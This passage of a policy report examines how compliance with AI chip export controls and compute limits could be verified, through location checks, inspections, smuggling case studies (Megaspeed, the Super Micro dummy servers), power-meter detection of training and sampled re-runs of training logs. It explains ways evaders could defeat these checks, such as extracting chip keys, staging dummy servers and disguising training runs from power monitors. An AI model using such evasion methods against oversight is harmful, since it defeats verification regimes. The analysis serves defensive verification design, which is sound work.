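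The bill is close to becoming law. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, and the last lawmaker who needed to approve it did so on December 3, 2026, according to Eastland's sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of December 4, Congress had not released or voted on the final text, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The Trump administration had not endorsed the measure as of November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

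### The dispute over the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 because it considered the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to the news site Infobae. Trade groups had asked Congress in July 2025 to study feasibility first. They thought the technology needed to be validated at the scale of a global deployment.

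Supporters reply that this demand is circular, because companies can't test a system at global scale while opposing its deployment. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* also cites Nvidia's statement that software-based location verification is technically feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

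The spread of Fleet Intelligence weakens the claim that the technology is untested, but it does not show that the technology works against smugglers. Some of the supporters' claims are also optimistic. CAIS Action Fund says a delay-based check can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). Under the strict light-speed test, this requires a reply in just over half a millisecond, and many chips with honest operators could not reply that fast unless they were very close to a landmark.

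Another objection is that the new software could be a security risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the plan to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, after Cotton introduced the bill. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors (hidden means of access) or kill switches (means of disabling the chips remotely). It worries that foreign customers who distrust American chips will buy from competitors such as Huawei.

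CAIS Action Fund disputes the charge that location checks need a backdoor. It says that a delay-based check does not reveal what a chip is computing and that the owner would control the software. The bill also rules out requiring kill switches. These are good answers, but they may not reassure Beijing, because a later law could require more. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate and to verify that license before connecting.

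Supporters answer privacy concerns by saying that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would also limit what the government learns. The company that sold the chips would hold the count, so the verifier would need a separate right to audit it.

### What silence means

A remote check can query only chips that the verifier knows about, and some of those will not answer. A 2025 Reuters report in Air Freight News describes the result as two groups, one of chips that smugglers very probably have not taken and one that needs investigation. The second group includes several kinds of chip:

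- Chips in storage or transit have no power or network connection.
- Broken chips may be unable to sign anything.
- Chips in "air-gapped" data centers have no connection to outside networks, often for security reasons.
- Smuggled chips may be running normally in China behind a firewall that blocks the landmark's messages.

The landmark's measurements do not distinguish between these cases. The biggest weakness is during shipping. Avellar and Grunewald find that delay-based checks reveal little about chips before they reach a data center, and smugglers typically divert them in transit. For example, a shell company in Malaysia can import chips legally, relabel them and send them to China. The chips never send a first reply, and by the time the verifier decides that the missing reply is suspicious, the company registered as their owner may no longer exist.

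Silence still helps inspectors narrow the search. Suppose a register lists a million chips, of which 40,000 are silent for innocent reasons, and every diverted chip is silent too. Inspectors can then sample only the silent chips. The table shows how many they must check for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one diverted chip.

| Diverted chips | Checks if drawn from the whole register | Checks if drawn from silent chips |
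|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 230 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 93 |
| 100 | 23,000 | 910 |
| 10 | 206,000 | 8,200 |

Remote counts save less inspection work when more chips fail to respond for legitimate reasons. Owners can reduce the number of unexplained cases by reporting which chips are in storage or under repair, and inspectors can check these claims by asking to see the chips. Repeating the queries also helps, since chips in a delayed shipment will eventually go into service. For air-gapped sites, the Chip Security Act would allow on-site audits or certifications instead. A verifier could arrange these before the first remote count so that chips at those sites are not added to the list of suspicious cases.

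If a chip's round-trip time suddenly rises from its usual 3 milliseconds to 40, someone may have moved the chip, or the data center may have changed its network connection. IAPS therefore treats such a change as a reason to investigate rather than proof of smuggling.

### Stolen keys and the need for visits

The smuggler in the table let the chips stop replying, but if someone extracts a chip's key, another computer can use it to answer for the chip. That computer could be in Singapore, close to the landmark, while the chip works in Shenzhen. Its replies would be fast and correctly signed, so they would pass the timing test, which only locates the machine that has the key.

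In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that people with physical access to a chip could extract its key. They propose instead identifying each chip by its hardware fingerprint, the measurable ways it differs from other chips. Their prototype recognized previously fingerprinted chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

IAPS expects delay-based checks to deter most smugglers, especially those who fear exposure, but not necessarily a well-funded state that cares little about getting caught. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they are still a cheap deterrent for large data centers, where a cheat would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. The bill's sponsors also conceded that "no tool is foolproof" in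 a March 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Cotton.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using remote checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This works against chips that don't reply but would miss a successful forgery, because its reply looks normal. The verifier therefore also has to visit some chips that answered normally. If 10,000 of the million chips are in China and stand-ins answer for them, inspectors need about 220 random visits among the 960,000 answering chips to have a 90 percent chance of finding one missing. That is almost as many visits as they would need without remote checks.

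An inspector on site can find the chip, read its serial number and connect to it directly to have it sign a new challenge, which a non-working replica can't do. If inspectors check 300 randomly chosen chips that answered and find all of them in place, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the replies were false. In a stock of 20 million, nearly 200,000 chips could still be missing. Checking 3,000 chips would reduce that limit to about 20,000.

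Nvidia says it will also check customers' sites after delivery to make sure that chips remain where they should be. Those visits would test the remote count only if Nvidia chose some of the chips to inspect at random from those that had responded normally.

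## How would inspectors find chips that were never declared?

Site visits and remote queries both start from a list of chips, so neither will find a chip that nobody listed. To find unlisted chips, investigators have to compare records the evader does not control. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China.

### How large the gap may be

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but roughly a third of China's.

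Nobody counted these chips. Epoch AI made two estimates, one from each end of the smuggling route, and combined them.

The first estimate starts with 12 alleged cases of diversion, taken from indictments and investigative journalism. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of that total. Some allegations may be false, and some chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, then subtracts about another 20 percent for inaccurate reporting. Using the midpoints of these ranges gives about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

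The last step is to divide by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggling that journalists and the authorities have noticed.

| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled, if known cases come to 150,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Nobody knows the detection rate, because measuring it would require knowing the total. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent, influenced by estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Its range is 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. The wider range changes the estimated total by a factor of eight, while the range for the accuracy of the reporting, 61 to 94 percent, changes it by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if courts settled every known case.

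The second estimate comes from the resale market in China, where selling the chips is legal and vendors talk to reporters. It is the number of vendors multiplied by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. If 75 vendors sold 2,000 chips each, the total would be 150,000. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82 percent of the trade, which would raise the total to 183,000.

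Sellers' claims about their stock are weak evidence. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024. The researchers called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method 700,000. The upper end of each method's 90 percent interval is about nine or ten times the lower end. The combined interval is narrower because Epoch AI averages the two sets of simulated results, so a high error in one can offset a low error in the other. Averaging them this way is reasonable if the errors are independent. But some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, so the combined interval may be too narrow.

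### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023 by the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 on its own visits to Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000, or 37 percent of the imports, uncatalogued.

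The larger figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. More than half of the imported hardware was from Nvidia's Blackwell line, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centers. An Nvidia official said the company had also checked warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the chips in the warehouses made up the difference.

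That discrepancy is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because chips can sit in storage for months and customs entries may use different dates or definitions from an inventory. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry, but by mid-November 2026 the authorities had announced no charges.

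Later that month, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that the company's hardware left the country, but Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that a Malaysian ministry is still looking into it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), told senators on December 3 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he accepted that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

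Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census will not reveal chips left out of it unless someone compares the count with what Megaspeed's suppliers shipped. A sample has the same limit. If inspectors drew serial numbers from an inventory of the 86,000 chips that Nvidia saw, they could find every sampled chip in place and still miss any chips that were not in the inventory.

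Suppose instead that inspectors had a list of all 136,000 imported chips and that 50,000 were missing. Five random checks would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. After 400 checks, the inspectors could estimate that roughly 44,000 to 56,000 were missing. A full count would also give them the serial number of every missing chip.

Serial numbers are useful because chips can reappear in other people's paperwork. In November 2026, Bloomberg found that a Chinese company had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips as collateral for a loan. The rack was in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. Reporters entered its serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Three days after the report, Gigabyte said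 it had traced the equipment to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not name the customer, and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the rack.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In the other large case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers prepared for inspectors. An indictment unsealed in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert American servers to China. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Fortune (2026) identifies Liaw as a co-founder of Super Micro. Super Micro was not a defendant.

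The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. It also alleges that a logistics firm repackaged servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

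To satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers where the real ones were supposed to be. They allegedly used some of the dummies for an audit in August 2025 and again for a Commerce Department inspection. According to the Department of Justice, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer before the inspection to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports, citing the indictment, that an auditor from the manufacturer was enjoying himself elsewhere at the buyer's expense when he should have been on site for a separate inspection.

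Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, while Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Sun's plea covered four counts, including smuggling and obstruction of justice (ServerNews, *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, 2026). The plea does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang.

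If the allegations are true, the quality of the checks mattered far more in this case than their number. An inspector who counted every box and read every label could have missed the dummy servers, but one who switched on five servers chosen at random would probably have found one. If half the servers were dummies, the probability that those five included at least one would be 97 percent.

In testimony to a House committee, Allen cited an earlier example, a December 2024 report that smugglers who expected an inspection had copied the serial numbers of smuggled servers onto other equipment.

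Inspectors could also have asked where the buyer planned to power the servers. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers contained about 80,000 chips. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of power for the server and cooling, so that many chips would need more than 100 megawatts, as much as a large data center uses. The indictment alleges that the buyer had no capacity to store or use so many servers. A supplier who asked for an electricity contract before shipping might have discovered this without visiting a warehouse.

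### From the factory to the customs desk

Smuggled chips are usually made and sold openly at first, so inspectors would find them missing if they compared factory output with the total number of declared and destroyed chips.

Inspectors could find undeclared chips by comparing declarations with production, but they would need exact production records. Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips through October 2025, and Epoch AI used that figure to check its own revenue-based estimates. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled through 2025 is 466,000, or about 7 percent of those shipments. An outside estimate of production could easily be wrong by that much.

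A chip factory could hide chips by underreporting how many of them work. Chips are made on silicon wafers, and some on each wafer are defective. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 chips each, and 80 percent of the chips work, for a total of 480,000. If the factory reports that only 78 percent work, it can leave 12,000 working chips out of its records, and inspectors would have trouble telling this from an ordinary bad year. Measurement error at a plutonium plant creates a similar problem.

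Comparing chip output with memory deliveries would expose this unless the memory supplier joined the scheme. Inspectors could also examine the rejected processors to confirm that they were destroyed.

Two governments can compare their trade records in a similar way. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain such a gap, since smugglers have to mislead Malaysian customs but have less to fear from Chinese customs. But countries also record origins and values differently, so trade figures rarely match exactly even for lawful goods.

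Individual customs records can be more revealing. One listed a shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai as "storage chassis" but under the product code for computing servers. The items were priced at $264,108 each, far too much for storage equipment but about right for servers with Hopper chips, The Straits Times reports.

This kind of search is laborious and seems to catch only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works with public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the $3.2 billion discrepancy in the Malaysian trade figures. The group also found Chinese universities and research institutions buying 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts.

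### Looking for buildings

If records don't reveal undeclared chips, inspectors can look for where the chips are running. Ten thousand H100s need about 14 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. Satellite images can show construction, substations and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show waste heat. But a site with 16 H100s needs only about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as a public electric car charger, and no satellite could pick it out. These methods are therefore of little use against an evader who spreads chips over many small sites.

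Inspectors can't tell what is inside a building from the outside, even if it is large. An operator could hide an undeclared cluster in a declared data center, where the power use and heat would look normal. Construction plans sometimes help. The plans for the Shanghai site specify how much computing its operators want per unit of electricity. Bloomberg found that Chinese chips would have great difficulty reaching that ratio, which suggests that the operators were counting on foreign chips.

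A verifier needs a good way of choosing undeclared sites to inspect and the right to demand visits to them at short notice, known as challenge inspections. Suppose a country has 1,000 large buildings with unexplained power use, and five of them contain hidden clusters. Analysts use satellite images and electricity records to flag four of the five, but they also flag 5 percent of the innocent buildings, or about 50. Inspectors would have to visit all 54 flagged buildings to be sure of finding the four clusters. With a quota of 18 visits a year, as under New START, they could expect to find one or two in the first year.

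Tips can help narrow the search. Nuclear inspectors have relied heavily on intelligence agencies to find secret facilities, and chip smuggling involves many people who could talk, including drivers, brokers and technicians. Epoch AI points out that detecting a smuggling scheme eventually is easier than stopping a particular shipment, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. But eventual detection may come too late for a treaty. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly left in 2024 and 2025, and the indictment followed in March 2026.

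Some current sources of information would also disappear if Beijing joined an agreement and banned the resale market. Vendors who now advertise openly would have to hide, and reporters could no longer count them.

No single method works against every route, as the table shows.

| How chips stay undeclared | Where inspectors should look | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| A declared factory hides part of its output | Wafers, memory deliveries and rejected processors | A memory supplier joins the scheme |
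| A state builds a secret factory | Sales of chipmaking machines, satellite images | The state makes its own machines |
| A buyer diverts chips after an open sale | Factory serial numbers, customs records, tests that switch chips on | Stolen identities, or a buyer that dissolves before the first check |
| A holder reports working chips as broken | The chips that it returns as scrap | Convincing replicas |
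| An owner never registers old chips | Past sales, repair and warranty requests | Private resale, with no further contact with the maker |
| A group spreads chips over many small sites | Patterns in purchases, tips from staff | Many unconnected buyers and few people who know |

### Estimating what two lists both miss

If investigators have two incomplete lists of hidden sites, they can sometimes estimate how many sites are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and see what share of a second catch has marks.

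Suppose one team searches electricity records and finds 40 undeclared data centers. A second team works separately from shipping records and finds 30. Twelve sites are on both lists. The second team therefore found 12 of the first team's 40 sites, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the hidden sites, then its 30 sites are 30 percent of the total, and the total is 100:

estimated total = (sites on list A × sites on list B) / sites on both lists = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

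The two teams have found 58 different sites between them, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. Because the teams found only 12 of the same sites, a 95 percent interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130.

The larger problem is the assumption that being on one list doesn't affect a site's chance of being on the other. Suppose that 50 of the 100 operators are careless, and each team finds 60 percent of their sites. The other 50 are careful, and each team finds only 10 percent of theirs. Each list then has 35 sites on average, with about 18 or 19 on both. The formula gives a total of 66, a third too low, because the careless operators' sites tend to appear on both lists, which makes the searches look more thorough than they are.

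Suppose another 100 sites run on their own generators and use chips from a secret factory, so they cannot appear in electricity or shipping records. The two lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 100 when the true number is 200. Collecting more of the same records would narrow the interval around this wrong estimate.

Missed matches cause errors in the other direction, making the estimate too high. If shell companies keep the teams from recognizing four of the 12 sites they both found, the teams will count only eight matches and estimate a total of 150.

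The smuggling cases show how badly the method can fail. Epoch AI does not use it, but its evidence includes a list of 12 diversion cases and a list of six named sellers or smugglers on the resale side, with five entries on both lists. The formula would give a total of about 14, only one more than the 13 already known. That is implausible given Epoch AI's median assumption that three-quarters of smuggling goes undetected. The lists overlap so much because journalists often followed the same chips through both stages instead of searching each stage separately.

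Inspectors could avoid relying on either list by sampling buildings instead of chips. Suppose a country has 5,000 buildings with enough power for a large cluster, including those with their own generators. Inspectors visit 200 at random and find no hidden clusters. If they would have recognized one, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 75 of the 5,000 buildings contain any.

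## Can the work done on AI chips be accounted for?

A chip in the right rack may still have trained a prohibited model, and it keeps no trace of the job once its operator clears the memory. Inspectors who arrive afterwards have nothing to count unless somebody recorded the work as it happened.

The easiest records to get are the holder's own. Cloud companies already keep usage data for billing, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers use such records to calculate how much computing each customer has done:

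compute = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. A customer could stay under a limit by splitting its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share information. The verifier would also need a way to tell whether the records are true and complete.

Baker and colleagues use "compute accounting" to mean verifying how much work a set of chips did and how much of that work the declared jobs explain. If the declared jobs explain nearly all of it, the chips had no capacity left for a large undeclared job.

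### A 1 percent remainder

Suppose a holder has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, about the speed of an H100. If they run at full speed for 90 days, they perform

10<sup>15</sup> × 100,000 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

A verifier who can explain 99 percent of this computation has done well by the standards of most audits, but the unexplained 1 percent is 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, enough to train Google's PaLM three times. The table shows how small the unexplained remainder must be to rule out a hidden run of a given size.

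| Training run or threshold | FLOP | Share of the fleet's 90-day capacity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.04% |
| Limit proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.13% |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.33% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.9% |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 13% |

The same percentage error hides more computation as the total grows, as with material unaccounted for at a plutonium plant. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 90 days, and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be less than a thousandth of 1 percent of that.

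Chips rarely run at full speed. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software, and about 50 percent is common in training. At 40 percent, the fleet would perform 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But the verifier doesn't know the true figure. If the holder declares work that amounts to 40 percent of capacity and the chips ran at 45 percent, the undeclared work is 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about as much as it took to train Llama 3.1-405B.

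Chips also repeat some work during training, often recalculating intermediate results because fetching them from memory would be slower. Suppose the holder attributes a quarter of the 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to this recalculation. If the claim is false, the holder has had 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP available for other work. Holders could also declare the same job twice, or submit code full of calculations that the chips never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest searching the declarations for near-duplicates, but they expect such code to be harder to detect.

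An operator could also hide work by falsely reporting chips as idle. Chips reported idle for 9 of the 90 days would have performed 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in that time if they were running at 40 percent of their peak speed. An electricity meter on each server should expose a claim this crude, since a working chip draws much more power than an idle one.

The verifier does not need to know the true utilization if it credits each declared job with only the chip-hours an efficient operator would have needed. But this penalizes honest holders who are inefficient. If a job needs 1,000 chip-hours at 50 percent utilization and the holder reaches only 40 percent, the job takes 1,250 chip-hours, and the extra 250 look suspicious although the holder hid nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest the verifier could help such holders improve their software.

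### What a power meter can show

The holder's software can't alter the readings of a meter on the power cable. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy limits the total work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how tight this limit is when the holder is trying to cheat.

The limit is loose because the energy per operation varies. It depends on the chip's voltage, on the format in which the chip stores numbers and even on which numbers it multiplies. The holder controls all of these, and the meter shows none of them. The cheat's energy budget is therefore

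hidden work ≤ (declared work × spread in energy per declared operation + spread in overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose the holder declares 100 operations, each of which could honestly use between 1 and 1.2 units of energy, and there is no uncertainty about overhead such as cooling. The verifier has to accept any reading up to 120 units. If the holder runs the declared work on the minimum 100 units, it can secretly use the other 20. That is enough for 40 hidden operations at half a unit each, provided they fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

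On Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, hidden work could equal 116 percent of the chip's capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work can use a simpler number format that the chip processes twice as fast. This worst case assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value most useful to the cheater, which may be impossible in practice. But a schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work still hid work equal to at least 41 percent of capacity.

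The limit fell to 5.9 percent when the verifier could re-run the declared work under the conditions observed on the chip and the holder accepted several other restrictions. If that figure also held for the fleet of 100,000 chips, the holder could hide up to 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than it took to train Llama 3.1-405B. The calculation also assumes that the power meter is perfect and that the declared work actually ran, which a power meter can't confirm.

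### Recognizing training by its power use

A ban on all training in a facility would be easier to check than a limit on operations, because the verifier would only need to detect that training had happened. In large training runs, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the facility's power use rises and falls as they switch.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for following this rhythm even when it drifts. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute observations. At that rate, an honest facility monitored constantly would set off about three false alarms a day.

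Only one of eight ways to hide training defeated the method. Drastically varying the amount of work in each step hid training in up to 73 percent of the observations. Over a whole day, the verifier still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much computing. These results are encouraging, but the power readings came from a simulation instead of a real data center, and other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm.

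A sensor closer to the chip gets a clearer signal. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering queries or training a small model. A detector learned to recognize the permitted work and flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Used as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

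The weak point is the recording of permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the holder's own chip. If the recording leaves out a permitted activity, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly while the chip is doing it, so the verifier will notice the mistake. Sabotage is harder to spot. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work but completely missed one kind of disguised training.

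Kimpson also describes two earlier tests from 2026 of a different approach, in which the detector learns from examples of training. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 percent accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent across nine types of chip. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43 percent against one disguise that was not among their detector's examples.

None of these detectors can show whether a training run had a permit or what data it used. If a rule allows some training and prohibits the rest, the verifier needs a record of each job.

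### Logging everything and re-running a sample

The weight snapshots in Shavit's proposal are the start of such a record. At random moments, built-in software briefly freezes the chip, copies the weights in its memory to the holder's storage and calculates a hash of them, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. The chip keeps the hash or sends it to a server the verifier trusts. An inspector can later read the hash and demand the weights that produce it.

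This file is only a fragment of a model, since a large model's weights are spread over many chips. To explain where it came from, the holder must supply a training transcript, which contains the settings of the run, the training data in the order used, and complete copies of the weights (checkpoints) saved during training. The holder must do this even for small runs, because an inspector can't tell from a fragment how large the run was.

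Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier picks random pairs of neighboring checkpoints, starts from the first, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the second. The holder would not want to show its data and weights to a rival, so Shavit suggests doing this on a small "trusted cluster" that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside world.

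If checkpoints are far apart, the holder has fewer to store, which matters because a single checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. But the verifier then has to repeat more work for each one it checks. *OVIG* (2026) treats the number of training steps between checkpoints as an adjustable setting for this reason.

Suppose the 100,000 chips ran at full speed and the holder divides the log of their work into a million equal segments. The log includes a prohibited run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, disguised as something harmless. That run takes up 0.13 percent of the segments, so 3,000 random checks have a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them. Re-running those 3,000 segments takes 0.3 percent of the original computing, about as much as 300 of the chips could do in the same 90 days. If the log were divided into ten million shorter segments, 3,000 checks would need only 30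 chips.

If all 3,000 segments pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.1 percent of the logged work was false, provided the checks would recognize a false segment. That limit is about 60 times tighter than the best result from power metering. But it applies only to work in the log, just as a sample from a register covers only registered chips. The verifier still needs a meter or some other independent measurement to limit the possible amount of unlogged work.

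The same sampling works for running finished models. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives an example in which a provider cheats on 10 percent of queries, and checking one of those queries reveals the cheating only 1 percent of the time. About 3,000 checks still give a 95 percent chance of catching the provider at least once, even if the service handles billions of queries a day.

### Why the log must come before the sample

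A holder who knows which segments the verifier will check can fabricate all the others. Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the holder has fabricated 300. If the verifier picks ten at random after receiving the complete log, it has a 97 percent chance of picking at least one fabricated segment. If the holder learns the choice before submitting the log, it can make those ten genuine, and the chance drops to zero.

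The holder therefore has to commit to the log first by handing over a hash of every segment, as in the scheme Karamuk and colleagues propose for private datasets.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) built a version of this for checking scientific training runs. The researcher posts one combined hash for each pass through the training data. An unpredictable number then determines which segments a second scientist will re-run. The draws should stay hidden until the whole run is committed, because a researcher who knows the last draw has happened can fabricate everything after it.

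Tests of the method covered 2,700 honest, sabotaged and fabricated runs of three small neural networks. The chance of catching a fabricated run was roughly what the basic formula for sampling chips predicts, with fabricated segments in place of missing chips. A separate test based only on statistics from the training process could not distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that replayed genuine statistics. The system rejected between 0 and 4.4 percent of honest runs, depending on the network.

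Re-running the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. But the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the network once, mainly because the second scientist also trained a complete network for comparison. That would be impractical for a frontier model. The networks had at most 500,000 weights, while gpt-oss-120B has more than 200,000 times as many.

Shavit suggests making the holder commit to the settings and training data even earlier, before the run begins. The holder can't know then which weights a snapshot will capture, so it can't prepare a false history that leads to them. This doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its training data during the run.

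### When an honest re-run gives a different result

Running the same program twice on AI chips often gives slightly different results, even when nobody has cheated. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a chip that keeps three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round the result to 100. Adding another 0.4 would again give 100. But if the chip added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. A busy chip may group its calculations differently each time, and the small differences accumulate over a long training run.

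The verifier has to decide how much difference to accept. A strict limit leads to false accusations, while a generous one lets a cheat make small changes. Short segments help because the differences have less time to grow.

Better solutions exist for finished models. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has the provider and the verifier start their random choices from the same number. An honest provider's output then has to match the verifier's almost exactly, and the provider needs no extra computing to produce the evidence. Baker and colleagues propose converting the weights to whole numbers, which chips can add in any order without changing the result. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, already offer a mode with repeatable results, although it requires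 rewriting much of the low-level code.

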